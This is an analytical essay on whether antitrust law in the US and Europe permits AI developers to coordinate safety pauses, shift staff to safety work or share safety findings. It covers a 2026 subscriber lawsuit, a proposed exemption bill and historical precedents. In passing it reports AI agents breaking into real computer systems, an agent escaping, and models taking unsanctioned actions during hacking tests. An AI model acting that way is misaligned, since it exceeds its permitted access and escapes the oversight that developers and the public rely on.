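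The comparison is imperfect because customers do not buy training runs, and developers that postponed one could still serve as many people as before. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts may decline to apply the per se rule if they have little experience with an arrangement, or if an industry cannot offer its product without some joint rules, as with a sports league. Developers already sell models without agreeing on how fast to improve them, so they would have to rely on courts' inexperience with the arrangement.

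The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all enforce the law. Even if a friendly administration promised not to sue, customers still could, and private plaintiffs normally receive three times what they lost. If a court found that a six-month slowdown had made subscriptions worth $5 a month less to 20 million customers, their loss would be $600 million and the developers would owe them $1.8 billion.

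### Slowing down alone and signaling to rivals

A developer that slows down on its own has made no agreement, so section 1 does not apply. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that even the plaintiffs who sued those companies in September do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

A developer may also watch its rivals and react. If Google read about Anthropic's November delay and then postponed a run of its own, the two would be acting in parallel without an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone does not support a section 1 case.

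Plaintiffs therefore look for further evidence of a deal. They may show that the companies talked privately beforehand, that they all changed course at once for no other apparent reason, or that each did something that made sense only if the others did it too. In an assurance game, a developer's decision to shift staff may look like part of a deal. A shared accident explains the decision better because it gives each developer its own reason to act, as when AI agents broke into real systems in July and each developer had reason to stop and check its test environments.

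Public statements are usually lawful, but a conditional offer to a rival is risky. In 2004, Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a public call how it would end a price war if its only rival did the same. The FTC used a separate law on unfair competition to accuse Valassis of inviting collusion, and did not allege that the rival had accepted. Valassis settled in 2006.

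In June, Anthropic said it would expect to pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so. That statement is similarly conditional, though Anthropic proposed no dates or amounts and was discussing a verification system that did not yet exist. A developer would face less legal risk if it announced that it was delaying its next training run by six weeks because its security was not ready, but conditional promises are useful in the race models.

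Companies may generally join in asking the government for new rules, even rules that would limit competition, so the July employee letter is easier to defend than a private promise would be. But informal encouragement from officials doesn't make a private deal lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and approval did not give oil companies immunity for propping up prices. The White House accord of September is voluntary, so developers that agreed to a slowdown at its meetings would still have to defend the agreement if someone sued.

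### Safety as a defense

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, so its members would not discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to inferior work and endanger the public.

The lower court had not determined whether that was true, and the Supreme Court held that it did not need to. The rule of reason does not allow a defense "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". The Court also held that engineers' frequent work on large projects affecting public safety did not justify an exception.

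Developers defending a joint slowdown would similarly argue that competition makes them build models faster than they can make them safe. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wrote that the 1978 decision arguably bars courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* also finds that public safety arguments fare badly under the rule of reason. Developers could therefore lose even if a court did not apply the per se rule.

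Developers could argue that the engineers' ban on competitive bidding applied equally to simple and complicated projects, whereas a pause could be limited to models that had failed a particular test. They could also point out that the Court left the society free to seek approval for a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids. Felstead suggests a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

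A better defense, where the facts support it, is that the agreement improves competition. If developers adopt a common safety test, for example, customers can compare models and companies can compete for the best score. This argument works for shared tests and standards but is much harder to make for a pause, which helps safety by stopping companies from competing for a while.

### How joint pollution research became an antitrust case

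American carmakers agreed in 1955 to share patents on pollution-control equipment. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest and their trade association. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that they were accused of "hindering and delaying" the equipment since 1953.

The companies settled after eight months of negotiation. They refused any settlement that required them to admit liability, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970). An earlier grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone. Because the case ended in a settlement, it shows what the government was willing to challenge but not what a court would have decided after a trial.

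The 1969 settlement barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information about emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to a summary in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981). The restriction on sharing makes some sense, because a company that has to share every invention with its rivals gains less by being first.

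The court later relaxed these terms. Its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed otherwise lawful joint research on pollution equipment but still barred the carmakers from agreeing to delay installing it. The judgment also exempted any agreement that the Justice Department approved in writing. AI developers might want a similar arrangement, though the carmakers got theirs only as part of a settlement.

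The carmakers allegedly delayed safety equipment, whereas a pause by AI developers would delay the dangerous product. A closer parallel to the carmakers' case would be an agreement that no developer will use more than 5% of its inference compute for monitoring, when OpenAI's monitoring uses compute equal to about 20% of the compute it monitors. Such an agreement would be bad for both competition and safety.

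### Three possible agreements, ranked by risk

The table ranks three simple agreements among the leading developers under US law. The rankings are judgments, because no court has ruled on a similar agreement.

| Agreement | Legal risk | Test a court would probably use |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety findings | Low | Rule of reason |
| Each give at least 30% of research effort to safety | Medium | Rule of reason, unless it looks like a disguised cut in output |
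| Start no training run above a set size for six months | High | Possibly the per se rule |

**Sharing safety findings** does not limit what anyone can build or sell. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, argues that collaboration on safety testing, incident reports and technical standards is ordinarily good for competition. Abbott is a former general counsel of the FTC who generally takes a market-oriented view, so his support does not come from a wish to slow AI down.

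Sharing safety reports can create a competition law risk if the reports also disclose commercial information. A report about an accident in an unreleased model could reveal to rivals what the model can do and when it will come out. The investment firm a16z (2026) told the agencies that exchanges of future output and innovation plans should remain "highly suspect". Developers could reduce the risk by sending reports through an independent body that removes launch dates and other commercial details.

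Congress has already given some protection to joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a 1984 law that Congress expanded in 1993, requires courts to judge a qualifying research venture by the rule of reason. If the members notify the government, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, which in the earlier example would be $600 million instead of $1.8 billion. Members that win in court may also recover their legal fees.

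The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so it could protect a joint safety laboratory or testing program. But the rule-of-reason protection requires a contract, which does little for a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw and wants to call a counterpart at another company the same day. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict the members' products, and agreements that restrict their other research unless the members need the restriction to protect the venture's secrets. A promise to do less capabilities work therefore probably could not qualify.

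**A 30% share for safety** is harder to judge because a growing company could meet it without reducing its capabilities work. The company's lawyers could describe the agreement as a quality standard, like a minimum number of factory inspections.

That defense weakens if the agreement also caps capabilities work at 70% of its starting level, because a plaintiff would argue that the cap's whole purpose was to slow the companies down. The cap is therefore the term most likely to make the agreement unlawful, though it also does the most to ensure that companies move staff to safety.

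The developers should at least make 30% a minimum. If each promised exactly 30%, a developer that wanted to give 40% would have agreed to compete less on safety, much as the carmakers allegedly did. The developers could also ask an independent standards body to recommend the figure and let each company decide whether to follow it. That would lower the risk, although another expert in the Chamber's survey warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

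A six-month limit on training runs most resembles a production quota. It directly restrains the work that leads to better products, even for a developer whose models have passed every safety test. If all the leading developers sign, customers can't switch to an equally good developer outside the agreement.

Some agreements to slow down are easier to defend under competition law than others. Felstead's 2025 paper examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. Each resumes after meeting set safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the developers commit to the scheme.

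| How the pause works | Felstead's view of the US antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, but with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
| The developers sign an agreement with one another | Considerable, with possible per se treatment |
| A law requires the pause | None for complying |

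Separate contracts with an auditor do not remove the competition-law problem, because each company knows the others have accepted the same terms, and a failed test at one company still stops work at another. But objective tests and an auditor with no financial stake in the results would make it easier to argue that the pause is meant to address a specific danger.

### Agreements about researchers

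Developers compete for researchers as well as customers, and section 1 of the Sherman Act protects both kinds of competition. In 2010 the Justice Department settled with six technology companies, including Google and Apple, over agreements not to recruit each other's employees. Google, Apple and two others later paid $415 million to settle employees' claims. Since 2016, the department has warned that it may prosecute such agreements as crimes when they are not part of a broader lawful collaboration.

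Each developer is free to decide on its own to move 100 people to safety. Competition law becomes a problem if several developers promise one another not to hire replacements, not to recruit anyone who has moved, or not to raise the pay of capabilities researchers during the shift. These promises would close loopholes, but they would leave researchers with fewer job offers and less bargaining power. Abbott's proposed protections for AI collaboration would not cover bare agreements on wages or output.

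Rivals who agree to limit compute mostly avoid the legal problem of agreeing to restrict hiring. A company that hires 100 new capabilities researchers gains little if it has no extra chips for them to use, so the other signatories have less need to control its hiring. A limit on compute might still reduce demand for researchers, but that would be a side effect, not an agreement about who can work where. Companies might be able to justify a narrow, temporary hiring restriction if a joint safety laboratory could not operate without it.

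### How European law differs

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it lists limits on "technical development" as an example. It can apply to American companies when their agreement affects European markets. The maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, or $4 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion.

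The European Commission used Article 101 against German carmakers in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group all had technology to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, using a fluid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014, they coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and the distance a car would travel between refills, and so avoided competing to make exhaust cleaner. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the arrangement.

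This was the Commission's first cartel decision that concerned only technical development, without price fixing or division of markets. AI developers therefore can't assume that an agreement is safe because it concerns research and not prices. But the Commission accepted some of the carmakers' technical cooperation, such as a standard design for the AdBlue filler neck. It objected to the companies agreeing on how good their products should be, and a ceiling on safety effort would be objectionable for the same reason.

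European law also has an exemption that American law lacks. Under Article 101(3), companies may keep a restrictive agreement if they can show that it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
- The companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

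In 2000, the Commission applied this exemption to washing machine makers that had agreed to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. The agreement reduced customers' choice, but the Commission accepted that lower electricity use would benefit both buyers and the environment. This case is much closer to an AI slowdown than the German carmakers' case, because the companies were giving up a harmful product instead of holding back a cleaner one.

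A six-month limit on training could meet some of the conditions. Developers would still compete with their existing models, and safer models would count as technical progress. The developers would find it harder to show that the limit was indispensable, because they would have to explain why separate pauses, shared tests or a smaller limit would not be enough. A lower chance of disaster would also be harder to measure than a lower electricity bill.

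In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield examined proposals for cooperation between AI companies, including OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival. They found the potential conflicts with competition law significant and little studied. Felstead sees a problem with the same promise under US law. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without making an agreement with that rival.

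### The missing federal guidelines

Much of the dispute is about uncertainty rather than what the law forbids. In September, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. Felstead concedes that courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's public models.

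His concern is that companies will avoid lawful work because they fear years of litigation. There is some evidence of this. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, who runs an industry safety group called the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation. They had a commercial reason to discuss it, since distillation costs them money. But the fear has not stopped all cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the forum to detect distillation.

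Companies used to have more official guidance, including guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines set out "safety zones" for agreements that the agencies would normally leave alone, such as those among companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Research ventures could also qualify if at least three other independent efforts could substitute for theirs. An agreement among all the leading AI developers would almost certainly fail both tests, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies would analyze agreements outside the zones.

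The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The FTC said the guidelines were no longer reliable and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented from the withdrawal, as Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*.

On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into possible replacements. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) lists information sharing and collaborations affecting workers among the inquiry's topics. The comment period closed in April, and on July 1 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still in progress. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told Semafor that he was open to "creative solutions" but had to protect the division's core work of policing unlawful collaboration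 (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

Developers can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it will not say. Even a favorable answer describes only its present intention. Reviews often take months, though during the COVID-19 pandemic the agencies aimed to answer urgent health-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

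New guidelines would help most with sharing safety findings, where the law is already fairly favorable and lawyers mainly need reassurance. They could also explain when the agencies would judge a safety-triggered pause by the rule of reason. But they would not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs, so a signed agreement to limit training would remain risky. Because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, developers could avoid that risk if Congress ordered the limit itself.

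## The 2026 lawsuit and the dispute over an antitrust exemption

Customers have already sued the leading developers for allegedly agreeing to slow down. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in Northern California. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI). The subscribers want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. No ruling had been reported by early December.

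### What the subscribers allege

Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and hope to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money.

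Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' approving replies as acceptance. They say the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew coordination was legally risky and went ahead anyway.

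The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, because that company remains accountable for its own choices. Huamani reported that they object to the companies taking a "shortcut" by agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or for an exemption. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to, since the Supreme Court's decision against the engineers' society makes it hard to defend a restraint on competition by pointing to public safety.

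### Where the case looks weak

To win damages, the subscribers must prove that the companies made an agreement that unreasonably restrained competition and cost subscribers money. How much evidence of harm to competition they need depends on whether the court applies the per se rule or the rule of reason.

The first difficulty is proving that there was an agreement. The executives' public statements gave no amount or start date for a slowdown, and saying that everyone should slow down is different from promising to do it. Lehane's remark is better evidence because it describes contact between rivals, but that contact could have been about shared safety tests. The remark also leaves out SpaceXAI, so the case against that company looks weaker.

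The request for an exemption could support either side. A company that asks for permission to hold certain conversations may know they are risky, but it may also be asking because it has not held them yet. Altman's statement is ambiguous too. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes him as welcoming consistent federal safety requirements and saying that OpenAI could "begin the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption. That sounds more like an offer to show that its models are safe than a promise to build them more slowly. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July letter as an early sign of coordination, but in it the employees asked for government help, which the plaintiffs say companies are free to seek.

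Proving a loss may be harder still. A subscriber paying $20 a month had spent only about $4 between Amodei's essay and the lawsuit. Since then the companies have kept releasing better models. OpenAI began its second pause two days after the lawsuit, but it did so because an agent had escaped. The plaintiffs can reply that the models would have improved faster without the alleged deal, but they would have to estimate how much faster.

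The injunction is a more realistic goal, because federal law lets private plaintiffs seek one against a threatened loss. If the companies ask the judge to dismiss the case, the judge will assume the alleged facts are true and decide whether they plausibly suggest an agreement. If the case survives, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages and question executives about those weeks of joint work. Even if the plaintiffs would eventually lose, that prospect could lead a company's lawyers to discourage further talks about pacing.

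### What the security-risks bill would exempt

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would allow much of what the subscribers object to.

| Part of the bill | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Risks covered, section 2 | Theft or misuse of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea; help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks; damage to critical infrastructure; loss of human control; AI improving itself in ways that create these dangers; and vulnerability to break-ins |
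| Sharing, section 3(a)(1) | Companies may exchange information or assistance about these risks in good faith |
| Slowing down, section 3(a)(2) | Companies may agree to delay or limit AI development, training, testing or release if they first notify the Justice Department in writing |
| Recipients, section 3(b) | A company that receives help must use it for security and have controls against other uses |
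| Proof, section 3(c) | A company claiming the exemption must prove its good faith and its purpose |
| Limits, section 3(d) | The sharing clause does not permit price fixing, dividing markets, boycotts or exchanging price and cost information; customers can still sue over conduct outside the exemption |
| Secrecy, section 3(e) | The department must keep the notices from the public |
| Injunctions, section 4 | The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an agreement that is likely to increase the overall risk |

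A six-month limit on large training runs could qualify for the exemption. The companies would have to describe the specific risk and the scope of the limit, but they would not need the department's approval or have to wait for a reply. The exemption would also cover most state antitrust law, but not European law.

The difficult condition is that security must be the agreement's "exclusive purpose", and no more than an insubstantial part of it may serve any other aim. A plaintiff would surely quote Amodei's remark about not sacrificing commercial advantage as evidence of a second purpose. The companies could answer that keeping their commercial positions makes the safety work possible, but they would have the burden of proof.

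The bill covers a joint shift of staff less clearly. If several developers lent researchers to a common safety laboratory, the sharing clause should cover it, because the bill's definition of assistance includes personnel. But if each developer promised to move its own researchers, they would not be sharing staff, so the promise would have to qualify under the slowing-down clause, which covers agreements that reduce risk "via delaying or otherwise limiting" AI.

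A cap on capabilities work at 70% of its starting compute is plainly a limit on development. A growing company could meet a 30% minimum for safety work without slowing down, so the minimum alone might fall outside both clauses, even though it threatens competition less. Developers could put the two terms in one agreement and notify the department of both. It would be safer for Congress to add a few words covering commitments of staff and compute to safety work.

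Another gap is that the list of forbidden conduct applies only to the sharing clause. The purpose test is therefore the main protection against a slowdown agreement that also divides customers or restricts hiring.

The Attorney General could seek an injunction against a slowdown based on the replacement argument, that slowing down would hand the lead to a more reckless developer. The Attorney General would have to show that overall risk was likely to rise. Private plaintiffs could not use that ground.

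The House version was introduced on July 23 with five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026), part of the American Institute of Physics' science policy coverage. Supporters in the Senate also tried a faster route through the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had at one point secured a narrow exemption in that bill. Neither chamber is known to have passed the separate bill.

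### The argument over an exemption

Developers have asked for different things. In September Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let rivals discuss a training limit, but it would not necessarily protect them if they adopted one.

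Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane, writing in Just Security, support the bill because it would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. This is a good reason for the sharing clause, since companies already avoid some exchanges that are probably lawful. The slowing-down clause needs a stronger justification, because antitrust law may well forbid what the clause would allow.

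In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out, so the administration's phrase "moat-digging" is a charge that the companies want protection from competition. The charge doesn't fit a voluntary slowdown very well, because the companies that sign can restrain only themselves, and a newcomer could keep building and catch up. It would fit better if the companies wanted expensive safety rules that a newcomer could not afford. The more serious danger in a voluntary slowdown is that the signatories stop competing with each other, spend less on training and match each other's prices. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has raised this concern, saying "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could collude.

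According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questions the companies' sincerity because they ask for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits. But the two requests are consistent, because a company that thinks competition makes it reckless could reasonably want either a law that binds everyone or permission to make a deal with its rivals. Ferguson's suspicion is more justified if the companies get only the exemption, because they could then choose when to slow down and when to stop.

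Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from outside the administration in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". They instead propose a structure for safety talks that could serve until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Supervised talks would reduce the risk that executives move from discussing safety to discussing prices or launch dates. But supervision would not make a training limit lawful, so the companies would still need another form of protection before agreeing to one.

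The antitrust experts who opposed an exemption in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce forum in November gave different reasons. One thought it better to regulate AI developers in advance, because their own incentives had not kept the public safe. Another expected that an independent standards organization could handle safety within existing law. A third doubted that Congress could write a coherent exemption for every case, and others worried that new technology would soon make it obsolete. Agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. At least one contributor did want an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, fearing a "slippery slope" without it.

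Many of them wanted guidance instead, but guidance would not have stopped the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing. Someone who rejects an exemption therefore has to either accept that developers probably won't agree to a firm limit among themselves or support having the government impose one. The expert who wanted regulation in advance is the most consistent on this point.

### Routes that need no new law

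Miller points to several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. Three could help with joint safety work, but only one of those three is likely to protect an agreement to slow down.

| Route | Protection | Speed | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A statement of the Justice Department's present intentions | Often months | The department |
| Research joint-venture filing | Rule of reason, and actual instead of triple damages | About a month after filing | Only the members |
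| Agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | A defense against federal and state antitrust claims, including private ones | About three months in a 2020 example | The President or a delegated official, and the Attorney General |

The simplest option is a **business review letter**, the Justice Department's reply to a company that asks it to review a plan. The department considers only proposed conduct, so developers have to ask before they start. It publishes the request and its answer, although companies can ask it to keep commercial details confidential.

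Sharing accident reports has a useful precedent. In 2014 the department told CyberPoint, a security company, that it did not intend to challenge a planned service for companies to exchange information about cyberattacks. But the department can change its views, as it did in 2020 when it backed away from much of a favorable letter it had sent the engineering association IEEE five years earlier. A developer planning a six-month project could probably accept that risk, though private parties could still sue.

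A research joint-venture filing does not need government approval. Within 90 days of signing their agreement, the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC of their names and the venture's aims. The limit on damages takes effect when the government publishes a notice, or after about 30 days if it fails to. The exclusions in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act suggest that this route would suit a joint testing laboratory much better than a promise to do less capabilities work.

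**Section 708 of the Defense Production Act** is the only one of the three that could plausibly protect a joint slowdown. Congress passed the Act in 1950 to help the government secure supplies for national defense. Section 708 lets the President bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement, in these steps:

1. The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or preparedness.
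2. The companies develop an agreement at meetings that a federal official chairs and that the Justice Department and FTC attend.
3. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary.
4. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose.

Companies that follow the agreement then have a defense if anyone sues them under antitrust law, unless they acted in order to violate that law. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It held a public meeting on the draft agreement in May, and the agreement took effect in August.

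Using the Act to slow AI development would be unusual, because it normally helps companies produce more. But its definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the government could make a reasonable case for a slowdown after AI agents have broken into real computer systems. The agreement could limit training and commit each company to moving staff and compute to safety. The companies would still have to volunteer, and the Attorney General might insist on a looser limit or on shared testing alone.

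This procedure also comes closest to the supervised talks that Hanley and Rao want, with federal officials present from the beginning. It could build on the regular meetings in September's White House accord. The main obstacle is political, because the President would have to start the process, and his administration has dismissed the companies' request for an exemption.

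## Whether a shared shock or a government order would bring about the shift

A developer that moves staff to safety alone may fall behind, and a firm agreement with its rivals could break competition law. Some people, including Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, conclude that few capabilities researchers will move until an accident or a government changes every developer's incentives at once. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* quotes Aguirre as saying that it will take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" for people to stay in charge, and that governments need to step in. Amodei holds a milder version of this view. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his warning that even if most companies are careful, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

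### How a shock could work

An accident can raise the harm that each developer expects. In the two-player game, suppose an accident leads both developers to raise their estimate of D, the loss each would suffer in a disaster, from 80 to 200. The game then changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, in which each will shift staff if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the other will.

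Each developer also has to know that its rival is convinced. If it learns of the danger from a near miss in its own tests, it may see only a 20% chance that its rival has learned the same thing, and will then keep building despite its own alarm. A public accident avoids this problem because everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else does too. Published test results can also help. Axios reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each company could see that the other had the problem too.

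An accident also helps managers justify the shift to investors. Without one, a chief executive who takes researchers off the next model is asking shareholders to accept slower growth because of a danger they can't see. Some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, according to Axios, though another found the company's warnings credible. The pressure was still there in November, when Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in AI research was much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei had recommended, and interpreted this as a sign of pressure from investors and the race.

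Employees and voters can push in the other direction. On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that improves itself, Nolan reported. The policy professor Shobita Parthasarathy told Stanton that voters in the November midterm elections had shown they were "unhappy about AI". The Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, say AI will be a top priority in the Senate.

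### How a shock could fail

If everyone blames an accident on one company's carelessness, only that company becomes more worried. Suppose its D rises to 200 while its rival's stays at 80. If the worried company shifted staff, the rival would get 40 by building and 37 by shifting too, so it would build. The worried company can foresee this, and at D = 200 it loses less by building than by shifting alone. So neither company shifts staff, even though one is now much more worried about the danger.

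A company that stops to make repairs also gives its rivals an opening to win over its customers and researchers.

Attention may fade before anyone has organized a joint shift. Suppose D jumps from 80 to 200 and half of the remaining increase wears off every three months. To shift staff, a developer would need to be 40% confident at first that its rival would do the same, 68% after three months and 91% after six. After about eight months, D would fall below 100 and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Nobody knows the real rate, but developers probably have only a few months after a shock to arrange a joint shift easily.

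### What nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

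In October a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own safety standards. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities to inspect and grade each plant. INPO also circulates reports of accidents and near misses, and utilities lend it employees who later take what they have learned back to their own plants. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. Government rules also became stricter in that period, so the decline was not entirely due to INPO.

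The arrangement lasted partly because every utility feared that another accident anywhere could shut down all of the industry's plants. Federal law also made reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any one plant. INPO kept its grades from the public but shared them with the utilities' chief executives, and the industry's insurer used them in setting premiums. Better-run plants broke down less and sold more electricity, which meant much of the safety work paid for itself.

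Peer pressure still needed a regulator's backing. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant had not improved enough. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had also ordered every plant to have an engineer on each shift to advise the operators on safety. That order directly put people into safety work, and inspectors could easily check compliance.

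Nuclear utilities had far less to lose by cooperating than AI developers do. Most were local monopolies, so lending an engineer to INPO did not help a competitor, and they could pass the cost of safety on to their customers. INPO is good evidence that an accident can lead an industry to share lessons and inspect its own members within a year, but much weaker evidence that an accident would make close competitors slow down together.

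### The recombinant DNA halt

By 1973 biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Nobody had fallen ill from this work, but in July 1974 11 scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped invent the technique and were giving up part of their own lead.

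Scientists appear to have respected the halt until February 1975, when about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California. They replaced most of the halt with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on this approach, and laboratories that broke them could lose their grants.

The new rules also moved people into safety work. They required some experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and no suitable strain existed. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss and his colleagues at the University of Alabama spent more than a year making one. Biologists who wanted to run those experiments had to wait for the strain, so the whole field had an interest in the work succeeding.

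The halt shows that restraint can come before an accident. A new capability was enough to prompt it, because everyone in the field could see the capability and understand what it might do. But restraint was unusually easy in this case, because the halt lasted seven months and covered only some experiments, and public funders paid for most of the research. Competition soon strained the later rules. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other laboratories to copy the rat insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They said that they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

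### What changed after July 2026

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July are the closest thing to a shared shock that the AI industry has had.

| Developer | Before the break-ins | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A policy that requires safeguards during development of a Critical model | Two pauses, with an unpublished amount of staff and compute redirected |
| Anthropic | About 150 engineers moved to security and related work, and a month-long freeze on changes to training environments | Some training paused in the summer; a six-week delay and more than 100 staff moving in November |
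| Google DeepMind | Tentative support from Hassabis for a joint pause | No known pause, and four models in seven weeks |
| Meta | Nothing comparable known | No known pause, although it has reported similar escapes in its own tests |

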